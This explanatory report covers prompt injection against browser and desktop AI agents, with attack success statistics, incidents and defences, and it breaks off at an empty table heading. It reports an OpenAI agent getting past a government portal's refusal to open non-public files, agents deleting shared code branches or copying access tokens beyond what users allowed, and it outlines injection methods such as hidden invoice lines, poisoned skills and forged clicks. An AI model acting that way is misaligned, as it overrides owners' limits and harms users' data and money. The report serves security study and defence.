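Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude in Chrome (called Claude for Chrome in some reports) that let an attacker load a task without fooling the model. The attacker needed to control another extension in the same browser that could run code on Anthropic's claude.ai site. If that extension forged a click on a button there, Claude's extension would load the task as though the user had asked for it.

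The attacker could choose only from nine tasks that Anthropic had written in advance. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default, Claude still showed an approval box before reading anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran straight away. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" switched on.

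The software did not check that a real person had clicked. Browsers already label clicks that come from a script, and Manifold proposed a one-line fix that would reject them.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic partly fixed the underlying problem in May. Before then, another extension could send Claude any instructions, and Anthropic introduced the list of nine tasks in response. Manifold reported the remaining gap on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the wider problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 in July and found the same code. Anthropic had still not released a patch on 14 July.

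This finding is less serious than Zenity's in one respect. Manifold showed that a forged click starts the task, but an attacker would presumably need another step to get the contents of the mail out of Claude. The flaw is also easier to fix, because it is in ordinary software and appears whichever Claude model the user picks. Anthropic can correct it without making any model better at recognising attacks.

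### Losses to real users

All of these were tests, and there is little evidence that criminals have used the same methods successfully on computer-use agents. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

Counting incident reports as losses can overstate the number of victims. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, lists the Atlas messaging attack as having directly harmed users but also describes it as a proof of concept.

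Criminals have begun to target other kinds of agents, which don't need to operate a screen. Zenity (2026) also reported an active campaign that used "skills", packages of instructions that people download to teach an agent a task. The attackers copied legitimate skills, waited until the copies had a clean record, and then added instructions to collect passwords and access keys from developers' machines. The affected family of skills had more than a million installs in total before the hosting companies removed it. Zenity doesn't say how many people lost anything.

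The lack of confirmed losses is only partly reassuring. Jones and colleagues found that an agent's actions can look like the user's own in the logs, so some victims may not know that an agent was involved. Gulf News also describes the use of AI browsers as modest so far, which gives criminals less reason to target them.

### Injections on the open web

Another way to estimate the danger is to search the web for pages that already contain instructions for AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases, using about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers then reviewed the matches to remove pages such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

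The reported total of about 15,300 injections would be about one for every 78,000 addresses, but it includes some 3,300 found separately through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Common Crawl alone had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one affected page in 124,000.

Very few of the injections found in Common Crawl would hurt a user. Website operators put about 80% of them on their own sites, often in technical parts of the page that visitors never see. Many are meant to spoil the output of programs that copy the site's content, and the most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are meant to prevent the reuse of personal information, expose automated visitors, or get a good review. Only 13 injections, on ten pages, were meant to steal data. When the researchers had 13 models summarise affected pages, the models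 followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials.

A crawl like this also misses a lot:

- **Private content.** Common Crawl doesn't collect people's emails, calendar invitations or downloaded files, and Zenity's and Martin's attacks used all three.
- **Unusual wording.** A search for known phrases misses an injection that uses none of them or that sits inside an image.
- **Unlinked pages.** Common Crawl mostly finds pages through links and site indexes. An attacker can make a new page and send its address to one victim.
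- **Later changes.** The archive came from a single month, the same one in which OpenAI released Atlas.

The study is good evidence that an agent reading random public pages in late 2025 would rarely have encountered a dangerous injection. It doesn't measure how likely the bookkeeper's agent is to encounter one, because someone trying to rob her company would send her the injection in an invoice rather than put it on a public page.

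### Harm from harmless instructions

Agents can also do damage while carrying out a reasonable request. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a test of this called OS-BLIND, with 300 tasks handwritten by two experts for a Linux desktop, using a browser, office programs, a simulated Gmail and other software. The instructions contain nothing suspicious, and the danger becomes apparent only as the agent works. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward a document to someone outside the organisation, and the document turns out to contain confidential login details.

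Each agent attempted every task three times, and the researchers counted a task as harmful if any attempt ended in actual harm. Opening a phishing site didn't count unless the agent also entered personal information. A language model evaluated most of the results against written descriptions of the harm, and its judgments closely matched those of human experts.

In 159 of the 300 tasks, somebody has set a trap, such as a phishing site or a misleading pop-up. The other 141 are closer to harm without an attacker, because the damage comes from what the agent does in carrying out the request.

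| Agent | Tasks with a trap | Tasks where the agent's own work causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 dividing up the work | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Six open-source agents, on average | Over 96% | Over 90% |

Opus's 40.4% is the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts did harm. The share of individual attempts that did harm is therefore between 13.5%, if one attempt did harm on each of those tasks, and 40.4%, if all three did. The researchers also chose every task for its danger, so the results don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. The Claude models date from 2025, and Anthropic has released several since.

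The pattern in these results may hold longer than the exact figures. When the researchers rewrote the same tasks as openly malicious requests, the agents did much less harm. The models mostly considered safety in the first few steps and rarely did so later, after the credentials or the phishing page had appeared on the screen. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* failed in a similar way, losing track of the user's constraints during long tasks.

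Sonnet caused harm on 73% of all tasks when it worked alone, and on 92.7% when GPT-5 split each task into pieces for it. A model that receives only "attach this file" and "press send" has little chance of noticing that the whole task leaks the file.

No single missing boundary explains these results, since the user had asked the agent to send the document. A rule enforced outside the model against sending login details to outsiders would have prevented that leak. Other cases, such as an agent writing something misleading in a report, are harder to cover with a rule.

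### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model entered a restricted part of a website run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health insurance programme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the Medicare statistics portal denied the agent's request for information. The agent then got around the restriction and opened files that were not public.

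Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and Australian officials do not believe the agent saw anyone's medical information. OpenAI said its own review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed" and that its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

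The agent was trying to answer a legitimate question and treated the refusal as an obstacle, with no malicious page or injected instruction involved. A person might do the same, but most would recognise the government website's refusal as an instruction to stop. Since the model was still in training, the incident is better evidence of how agents respond to obstacles than of how safe any desktop product is.

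The portal's access control didn't keep the agent out, and OpenAI had let a model in training send requests to live government websites. A list of approved sites, enforced outside the model, could have stopped the agent from reaching the portal.

OpenAI did not become aware of the access until August. It notified Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, with a message to a general Services Australia inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. He also said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had failed to detect the breach.

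## How often do attacks succeed, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Testers run many attacks and report an attack success rate, the share in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for Claude range from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

### Attempts and scenarios

A tester could turn the bookkeeper's invoice into a scenario, with a task for the agent (enter the invoice) and a goal for the attacker (get recent statements sent to an outside address). Each version of the hidden line that the tester tries is one attempt. Suppose the tester writes ten scenarios and makes 20 attempts at each, and ten of the 200 attempts succeed, all in two scenarios. The success rate is 5% per attempt but 20% per scenario, because two of the ten scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

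A rate per scenario means little without the number of attempts, so testers usually report success "after *k* attempts". That measure is relevant to an attacker who is trying to rob one company and can send it a new invoice every week, while the rate per attempt is relevant to a criminal who sends one invoice to thousands of companies.

### From one attempt to many

If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that one outcome has no bearing on the next, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

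1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200. On this reasoning, a low success rate offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

Some tests measured both ends, so the formula can be checked. Most of the figures below come from the safety and capability reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, called system cards, including the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Those in the first two rows come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan, a security company that works with Anthropic, supplied the attacks in every row. For the screen tests, it used Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attacks as it goes.

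| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, screen, with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | Almost 100% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
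| Opus 5, screen, no safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and the last row shows why. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. About 15 succeeded, all in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 got through. Further attempts at the other 13 scenarios added nothing to its score.

The formula can still hold inside a single scenario. If scenario *i* has its own success rate *p*ᵢ, the share of *n* scenarios that an attacker breaks in *k* attempts is the average

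(1/*n*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*].

This average is never higher than the figure the simple formula gives for the overall rate, and it is usually well below it. For example, if one scenario has a success rate of 10% and another has a rate of zero, the overall rate is 5%, and the simple formula gives a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly break the first scenario and never break the second, so the average is 50%.

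Attempts within a scenario aren't fully independent either. An agent that ignores a fake message from the IT department will probably ignore a reworded version, so extra attempts help the attacker less, though they help more if the attacker learns from each failure. Anthropic's "one attempt" figures don't show this learning because they appear to be averages over all 200 tries. The 7.14% that Anthropic gave for Opus 4.8 under "1 attempt" reappears in the Opus 5 card as the share of all attempts that succeeded.

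Readers can't use a single-attempt success rate to work out the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Measuring the risk at 2,000 attempts requires a test of that length, because results at 200 can't be extrapolated that far.

If a criminal emails the same malicious invoice to 10,000 people whose agents read it, and each agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 20, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the actual number could be very different, because many of those people would be using the same model, and wording that works on one copy of it may work on most of them.

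### One model at 0% and at 79%

The screen tests matter most for an agent with control of the whole desktop. These are Anthropic's results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Model | Attacker | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken in 200 attempts | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
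| Opus 4.5 | Shade, November 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Stronger Shade, February 2026 | 28.0% | 78.6% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | Stronger Shade, February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | Shade, as in the Opus 4.7 card | 0.46% | 7.1% | 0.61% | 14.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Shade, as in the Opus 4.7 card | 7.14% | 50.0% | 5.11% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5 | Apparently the same | 0.54% | 7.1% | 0.25% | 7.1% |

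Opus 4.5 appears in the table twice, once for each attacker it was tested against. In November 2025, Shade broke none of the scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, which broke 78.6% of the scenarios against the same model the following February. The 0% was correct, but it mostly reflected the limits of the first attacker.

Anthropic said in February that it would use the stronger attacker in all later reports. If it did, the drop in attack success rate from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is a very large improvement. But in May it described its attacker only as the one from the Opus 4.7 card, so it is safer not to compare the two models' figures.

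The last three rows do seem to share a test, since Anthropic repeats the Opus 4.8 results unchanged in the Opus 5 card. They don't show steady progress. Opus 4.8 was much easier to hijack than the earlier Opus 4.7. Opus 5 was a large improvement on Opus 4.8, as Anthropic reports, but with extended thinking it only returned to about Opus 4.7's level. Making a model better at its work does not reliably make it harder to hijack, so a result for Opus 5 shouldn't be applied to Opus 5.5 or any later model without a new test.

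The safeguards in these tests mostly try to detect injections and alert the model. They roughly halved the attack success rate per attempt for Opus 4.6, but did much less for Opus 4.8. The number of scenarios that Shade broke against Opus 4.8 rose from seven to eight. Anthropic traced this to one scenario in which none of 200 attempts worked without the safeguards and one of 200 worked with them. This difference is chance, but with only 14 scenarios it changes the result by seven percentage points. If the 14 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, one broken scenario would be compatible with a true rate of up to about a third.

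Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use. In February it pointed out that the attacker had been optimised against Claude, that the scenarios were simplified, and that the agent could always find the injection. In July it added that a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every failed attempt. These points are reasonable but apply less to an attacker who prepares carefully. Anyone can subscribe to the same product, build a copy of a likely office task, and practise on it until an attack works, so that the victim sees only the final version.

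### The browser tests

Anthropic has changed its browser test even more often than its screen test. The scenarios, the number of attempts and the safeguards have all varied:

| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, 100 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | Not reported | 1.4% | Not reported |
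| February 2026, 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each* | Opus 4.5 | 5.06% | 16.2% | 0.40% | 1.5% |
| February 2026, same test* | Opus 4.6 | 0.49% | 2.8% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| May 2026, 129 new scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| May 2026, same test | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| July 2026, same scenarios, new safeguards | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
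| July 2026, same scenarios, new safeguards | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |

*Without extended thinking, because Anthropic measured the safeguards only in that mode. The May and July results are with extended thinking.

The November figures come from an Anthropic post about its defences. For that test, a smaller Claude model judged whether each attack had worked. Anthropic believed the model missed almost no successful attacks but sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. From February, a program inside the test environment checked the outcome instead, so even the two results for Opus 4.5 aren't directly comparable.

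The figures in the third column are much higher for May than for February because the test changed, not because Claude became more gullible. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 had fallen to nearly 0% on the older browser test, so Anthropic hired professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to look for new attacks in more complex web environments. Anthropic kept 129 of these environments out of the training of the models it tested. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 when it had no safeguards.

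The comparison with Opus 4.8 is unfair because the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and attacks found by testing on one model will naturally work well on that model. Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.8 in this test, but better in the screen test. Anthropic warned that the set of attacks might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8 and other models.

Two rows show the same model, Opus 4.8, with different safeguards. In May, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. By July the figure was 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts, this time measured with *auto mode*, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode uses detectors to look for injected instructions in whatever the agent reads and a classifier to block dangerous actions, and an attack has to get past both.

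### Comparisons between companies

Anthropic long relied on Agent Red Teaming (ART) to compare its models with other companies' models. Gray Swan developed this benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, collecting attacks from a contest with thousands of participants and keeping those that worked on several models. ART tests agents that call tools, but it has no tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen.

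Results from ART also need care. The 63% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, used above to check the formula, fell to 16.5% in the February card. The higher figure probably included direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, while the lower one covers only indirect injection. Anthropic and Gray Swan had also corrected grading errors. With extended thinking, the success rate after 100 attempts was 21.7% for Opus 4.6, 6.0% for Opus 4.7 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic retired the benchmark in mid-2026 because its recent models were so close to the best possible score that the remaining differences were mostly noise.

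Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, does include tasks done through a screen. Gray Swan built it with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. In each scenario, the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files, taking over a system or making a payment.

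| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, a higher success rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5. Claude had no safeguards beyond the model itself, while the other models ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with some protection. This difference favours the competitors, if anyone. However, Anthropic published the comparison and chose to highlight this benchmark. It also excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because contestants had developed some of the attacks on that model, the same problem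 as with Opus 4.7 in the browser test.

The IPI benchmark came from a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and computer use. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. They did so 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are averages over all attempts, including first guesses and bad ideas, whereas a criminal would reuse the attacks that worked.

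OpenAI and Google publish much less about their models. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had one injection test, which used known attacks on connectors and gave a single score. It reported no results for browsers, screens or repeated attempts. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had no injection results. Meta used AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks for agents.

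A missing figure doesn't show that a product is weak. OpenAI and Google may run tests they don't publish, and Zenity judged Atlas the best protected of the browsers it attacked. But customers can't use what the vendors publish to compare how well these agents resist on-screen attacks. Vendors also get little reward for openness, since VentureBeat's headline was about the 31% of attempts that had hijacked Anthropic's agent without safeguards.

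### Tests by university researchers

Academic groups have no product to defend, but their tests go out of date quickly. Liao and colleagues at Ohio State University built *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark of 864 test cases that connects a virtual desktop to copies of ordinary web services, so that an injection on a website can lead to damage on the computer. In most of the testing, they started the agent at the injection so that an agent that failed to reach it wouldn't count as secure.

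In one study, attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 42.9% of cases and against OpenAI's Operator, the most resistant agent tested, in 7.6%. Agents often tried to carry out the attack but weren't competent enough to complete it, and the highest rate of attempted harm was 92.5%. When agents had to find their own way to the injection, attacks succeeded most often against Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer and more capable model, at a rate of 60%.

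A low attack success rate, the usual measure, can mean that the agent recognised the attack, or that it obeyed but then clicked the wrong button. Protection that depends on such mistakes disappears as agents improve. Counting attempted harm as well as successful attacks can distinguish the two cases.

*VPI-Bench*, by Cao and colleagues (2025), focuses on instructions visible on the rendered page, which an agent can read from a screenshot. It has 306 test cases on imitations of five kinds of service, including email, messaging and shopping. On some services, the attacks deceived computer-use agents up to 51% of the time and browser agents up to 100%. Adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions helped only a little.

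All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones would probably do much better. The test designs are still useful because they cover attacks that start on a web page and reach the user's files, which browser-only tests leave out.

### Has Opus 5 solved injection in the browser?

The July result started an argument about whether prompt injection is nearly solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios a big deal, because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that with layered defences the attack success rate "drops to ~0", according to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more cautious, arguing in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*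 (Schneier on Security, 2026) that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

Opus has become more resistant to attacks even without safeguards. Attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5. Auto mode stopped the attacks in those 11 scenarios and in the 71 where Mythos 5 had failed without it, which shows that the safeguards provide much of the protection.

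However, the zero applies only to browser work in Claude Cowork with auto mode on. Cowork always runs the injection detectors, but Anthropic published no browser result for the detectors alone, so the risk for someone who leaves auto mode off lies between 0 and 11 scenarios in 129. The zero also doesn't cover control of the whole desktop, which was the subject of the 14-scenario test. In that test, an attack still succeeded in one scenario with the detectors running.

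The attacks were probably old, too. Anthropic presents its browser test as adaptive, but the July card repeats the May results for Opus 4.8 exactly, which suggests that the test reused attacks red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7. If so, nobody in this test was looking for weaknesses specific to Opus 5. In May, Anthropic also ran a one-week contest in which experts attacked Opus 4.8 and other models directly, without knowing which was which. The equivalent for Opus 5 wasn't ready when the July card came out.

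If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users will meet, a result of zero would mean, at the usual 95% confidence, that the true rate could be as high as 2.3% of scenarios. They are not a random sample, because attackers will look for whatever the sample left out.

Anthropic's own record is the best reason for caution. It has reported zero, or nearly zero, three times before:

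- Opus 4.5 on the screen, in November 2025. A stronger attacker broke 78.6% of the scenarios three months later.
- Opus 4.6 in coding, in February 2026. Gray Swan then trained a new attacker on Opus 4.6 and earlier models, and it broke 60% of the coding scenarios against Opus 4.7, the next model in the line.
- Opus 4.8 on the older browser test. The new set of attacks broke 62.8% of the scenarios when the model had no safeguards.

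Each time, Anthropic concluded from the low figure that it needed a harder test. Unlike the earlier results, the July result was measured with a second layer that checks the agent's actions, so an attacker has to beat both layers. The low figure might therefore hold up for longer, but testing that would require a new attacker trained against Opus 5 with auto mode switched on.

These tests also leave out some attacks. In December 2025 and January 2026, Zenity reported taking over accounts through Claude in Chrome, soon after Anthropic had published an attack success rate of 1.4% for that extension with safeguards. Both findings can be true because an attacker needs only one method that works. The forged click that Manifold found started a task without injecting any text, so no injection rate could include it.

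An attacker can also change a value the agent uses without changing its task. Suppose the supplier's invoice contains no instructions, only a different bank account number. The agent enters the bill as the bookkeeper asked, and the company later pays a thief. A detector for injected commands would miss this because there are none, and a classifier for dangerous actions would miss it because entering a bill is an ordinary action. A test would count the attack as a success only if it compared the account number with the supplier's real one. Invoice fraud of this kind already works on people, but they can call the supplier when a number looks unfamiliar, while an agent told to copy the figures has no obvious reason to stop.

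## Can better models, filters and user approval close the gap?

A developer can try to stop the hidden line in the bookkeeper's invoice at several points in the agent loop. Training can make the model more likely to ignore the line, a filter can look for it in the screenshot, and a check can examine the action before it happens. The program can also pause and ask the bookkeeper for approval. All of these defenses lower the chance of harm, but they can't rule it out because they rely on a model or a person judging correctly every time.

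| Defence | Where it acts | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | Inside the model, as it chooses the next action | Attacks unlike those in its training, and false facts that contain no instruction |
| Input classifier | On a page or screenshot, before the model receives it | Wording it doesn't recognise, and instructions that the user pasted in |
| Action check | On a requested action, before the program carries it out | Actions that look like something the user agreed to |
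| User approval | At the same point, while the program waits | Anything that the request leaves out or the user doesn't read |

### Training and input classifiers

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to resist injection. Claude repeatedly attempts tasks that include simulated web pages containing injections, some of which look urgent or official. It earns a reward when it recognises the malicious instructions and refuses to follow them. This changes how the model tends to behave, but gives it no new information about who wrote a piece of text.

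An input classifier is a separate model that scans untrusted content on its way to the agent. Anthropic's classifiers look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When the scanner in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flags a suspicious passage, it leaves the passage in place and adds a warning to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for. Claude still receives the attack, so the defence works only if Claude follows the warning.

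In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison that roughly separates the two gains. An automated attacker had 100 attempts at each test environment, and Anthropic measured the share of attempts that succeeded against its browser extension:

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
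| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The attack success rate fell about tenfold between Sonnet 4 on its own and Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards. The change of model cut the rate by a factor of 1.7 (13.8 ÷ 8.0), and the safeguards cut it by a further factor of 5.7 (8.0 ÷ 1.4). The first factor may partly reflect differences between the models other than their training against injection. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than Sonnet 4.

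The original safeguards did almost nothing for Opus 4.5. The drop from 8.0% to 7.6% could easily be chance, since each figure in the table comes from only 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Anthropic then improved the classifiers and how Claude responds when they detect an attack. With those changes, even Sonnet 4, the oldest of the four models, resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.5 did without safeguards.

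These figures are out of date. By July 2026, Opus 5 resisted most attacks in a harder browser test without any safeguards, so training was by then providing much more of the protection. Anthropic said in 2025 that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk. It released the extension generally in 2026, saying in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that its injection defences gave it the confidence to do so.

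Better training and scanning won't help much when the malicious instruction comes from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work but included a step to read the colleague's cloud access keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had entered the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model, such as egress controls, would have prevented the theft.

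### OpenAI's automated attacker

Developers can only train a model against attacks they know about, so they need a supply of new ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to produce them. It works like this:

1. The attacking model drafts an injection, such as an email with hidden instructions.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
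3. The attacker uses that record to revise the draft, and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacks that work, so the attacker improves with practice.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent to ignore the attacks that succeeded.

OpenAI has an advantage over criminals because its own attacker can use the record of the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. When an attack fails, a criminal has to guess why, but OpenAI's attacker can find out whether the agent missed the instruction, recognised it as malicious, or nearly followed it.

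In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Other attacks took tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. In December 2025, OpenAI gave all Atlas users an agent trained against the new attacks. It also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

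This is a sensible way to find weaknesses early, but it is hard to tell how much it helped because OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before and after the update. An automated attacker also misses some attacks. Anthropic said a month earlier that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, and in 2026 OpenAI had to strengthen Atlas again after Zenity's attacks.

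### Checks on each action

An action check only needs to detect that the agent is about to do something the user didn't authorise, so it can catch mistakes that involve no attacker as well as attacks. Claude Code's auto mode includes such a check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its main target is overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic's own incidents include an agent that deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, and another that copied an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.

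In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit the current project without a check. Another model, the classifier, reviews riskier actions in two stages. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to stop and involve the user.

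The classifier receives only the user's messages and Claude's requested actions. Anthropic leaves out Claude's explanations so that a persuasive explanation can't get a bad action approved, and it leaves out files and web pages so that an injection in them can't reach the classifier. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post a project's passwords to a website "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask Claude to post passwords anywhere. This design also prevents the classifier from checking facts. If Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found that job in a list or made it up.

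In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work and missed about 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are overeager, and the classifier checks them all. At those rates, the expected results are:

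| | Goes ahead | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 1.7 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 986 | 4 | 990 |

The classifier makes about 12 blocks, and a third of them are mistakes. These mistakes do little harm if Claude can try another way. But on average, one or two of the ten overeager actions still go ahead, and if the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. A true rate between about 9% and 30% would fit the data, which would mean one to three misses in this example.

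As agents improve, a larger share of the classifier's blocks will be mistakes. If only one action in 1,000 were overeager, the classifier would still block about four harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be wrong. People who get used to mistaken blocks may start overriding the correct ones.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier using some of the results of a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19% of attempts when Codex had full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

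All of this is easier with text commands than with clicks, which give only coordinates. Anthropic says the automatic check in its browser extension can use the latest screenshot. The screenshot supplies the missing information, but it may also contain the attacker's text, which the Claude Code design keeps away from the classifier. The combination did very well in Anthropic's July browser test. Still, the 83% figure comes from coding work, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an agent that operates a whole desktop by clicking.

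### Asking the user

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted about 93% of these requests. People who see many requests pay less attention to each one, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If 990 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will accept 99% of them. The rate also doesn't show whether the 7% that users refused included the dangerous ones. Finding that out requires testing how users respond to a dangerous request.

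Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The command never ran, even if they approved it.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
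|---|---|---|---|
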